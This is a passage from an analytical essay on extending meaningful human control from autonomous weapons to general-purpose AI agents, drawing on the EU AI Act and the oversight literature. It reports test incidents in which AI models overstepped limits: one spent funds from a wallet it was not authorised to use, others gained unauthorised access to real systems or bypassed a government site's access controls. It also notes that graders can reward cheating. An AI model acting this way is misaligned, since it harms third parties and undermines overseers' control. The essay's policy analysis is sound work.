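**Limits set in advance.** The testers had not authorised the wallet, but evidently nothing prevented the model from using it. Wood's commander relies on stronger limits, such as a weapon's range. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That is a firm limit for a test, but an agent that books flights needs the internet, so its limits would have to restrict which accounts it can use and how much it can spend. Firm limits also depend on people setting them correctly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a separate case in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left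 a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

**Responsiveness to reasons.** The model's reasoning included the relevant reason, that the money belonged to someone else, but this did not change what the model did. Its action served the testers' immediate aim of completing the task but did not respect the owner's claim. One failure is not enough to show that the system fails the tracking condition. Judging that would require knowing how often the model stops in similar situations, such as when a wallet's owner is named or the sum is larger.

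**Causal share.** No person saw the payment before the model made it, so the human share of that decision was zero by Douer and Meyer's measure. The measure again leaves out how people set up the run, although the model could not have paid if they had kept it offline.

**Institutional layers.** OpenAI built the model, set the task, supervised the test and decided what to publish. Each role could have served as a check on the others, but the company took more than two months to find the payment. In another incident Forlini describes, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model graded the work unreliably, marking some of the responses incorrect and others correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warns that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, training makes the cheating more likely. A weak check can do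 more harm here than in a targeting staff, because the grader's mistakes may shape the model's later behaviour.

Outside oversight depends heavily on what developers choose to reveal. Of the 24 publicly sourced cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, OpenAI introduced a framework in September 2026 for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover these cases and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

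Investigators may also find it harder to establish why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the organisations deploying agents keep records for investigators, and treats an agent's written reasoning as useful evidence of causes. But OpenAI told Fortune that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Logs would still show what an agent did and whose credentials it used, though not always why it acted.

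### What weapons law supplies

The accounts of control over weapons rely on an existing legal and military structure. The law of war ties duties to each attack and to the people who plan it, and it applies to armed forces with a chain of command. Roff and Moyes's rule and the Geneva text's limits on area and duration both depend on this structure. A partial equivalent exists for cars, but there may be none for general-purpose agents.

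| | Autonomous weapon | Automated car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An attack, though its size is disputed | A journey | A request, which may lead to hundreds of actions |
| Area | The search area | Roads and conditions it can handle | Any account or website it can reach |
| End | The shutdown time | Arrival | None, if it keeps working in the background |
| Who has the duty | People who plan or decide on the attack | Driver and maker, under a regulator | Divided between user, developer and any business offering the agent |

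The lack of a chain of command matters most when something goes wrong. A commander can order an operator to stop and discipline one who refuses, but a developer has no such authority over its customers, most of whom have no training in how the agent fails. The owner of the wallet was not part of the arrangement and had not agreed to any of it.

Users and developers can create some of the missing structure. Before an agent starts, its user could sign an authorisation that lists the accounts the agent may use, its spending limit, the actions that need approval and when the authorisation expires. This resembles Devitt's advance control directive for military machines. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the authorisation, because a model that can rationalise using a stranger's wallet can also reinterpret a written rule.

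The authorisation should require approval only for steps that are hard to undo. If an agent takes 200 steps in an afternoon and its user spends 20 seconds approving each, the approvals take more than an hour and the user will probably stop reading the requests. If only three steps involve payments or messages to strangers, the user could spend five minutes on each and finish in 15 minutes.

Some arguments for strict control are also weaker outside war. Amoroso and Tamburrini's moral agency role extends to property, so it would cover the wallet, but whether a person or an agent reschedules a meeting doesn't affect anyone's dignity. Many of an agent's mistakes are reversible, so its user can reasonably accept less control over it than a commander should accept over a strike.

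### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

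Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires only a human *on* the loop, because nobody has to approve each output, though Calvert describes the Act as mandating human-in-the-loop mechanisms. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Like the American directive on weapons, Article 14 requires designers to make human judgement possible but cannot ensure that anyone exercises it. The hiring software could comply if it explained its scores and let the manager overrule them, even if the manager approved every shortlist without reading it. Another article obliges the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time those people must have for reviews, so an employer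 could set a pace that makes careful review impossible.

The duty also depends on a system's intended purpose. Software for selecting job applicants is normally high-risk, while an agent that manages a calendar is not. If a shopkeeper asks the calendar agent to rank 50 applicants, that use falls into a high-risk category even though the software hasn't changed. The Act can transfer the provider's duties to someone who changes a system's purpose, but a shopkeeper who has only typed a request cannot redesign the agent. Its developer could make it refuse such requests or switch to a mode with proper safeguards.

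Being able to stop a system does little to prevent actions that take only a second. OpenAI's testers could presumably have ended their run at any time, but the payment went through and they did not notice it for months. For agents, requiring human approval before an irreversible step is a better safeguard than a stop button. Article 14 is worded generally enough to include such a requirement but does not explicitly impose it.

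### Does the concept become too vague?

Some critics think that meaningful human control was already too vague for weapons and becomes vaguer as people apply it to other kinds of AI. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, support the concept but concede that it has no universally accepted definition and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation. They call it more a philosophy of control than a specific theory. Their own account covers understanding, intervention, responsibility, fairness and human welfare, and seems to include almost every quality people want in AI.

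In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. By Calvert's summary, she argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that authorities should certify machines for tasks they do better than people. Calvert replies that meaningful human control includes certification, because the certifier is a person with a role in the system, and that the concept's breadth is a strength.

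This reply supports the critics' case. If certifying a machine to work without an operator counts as human control, then the concept includes the main alternative to it, and a government commits to very little by promising human control. Calvert also reports that engineers lack established methods for rigorously testing such systems, and that nobody has settled how well a machine must perform to be certified. But an inspector can at least check whether a certificate exists and what it covers.

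Liu and Xu try to be more specific by matching control to risk. They would let AI decide alone on routine work such as data entry, let it make suggestions under supervision in content moderation, and leave the final decision to people in surgery or the use of weapons. This works for a system with one job, but a general-purpose agent may enter data, remove a comment from its user's website and order medicine in the same hour. Somebody would have to classify each action as it arises, and if the agent did this, it would also be deciding when a human has control.

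The critics are therefore right about a general duty to keep "AI" under meaningful human control. They are less persuasive about particular systems. The four properties have no agreed minimum, but even they are enough to show what is wrong with a three-second alarm or a shortlist that nobody reads. An agent could be just as easy to judge if its authorisation specified which accounts it may use, for how long, and who must approve what. Two inspectors with that document and a log of the agent's actions should usually agree on whether it exceeded its limits, but they might still disagree about whether the limits were strict enough.
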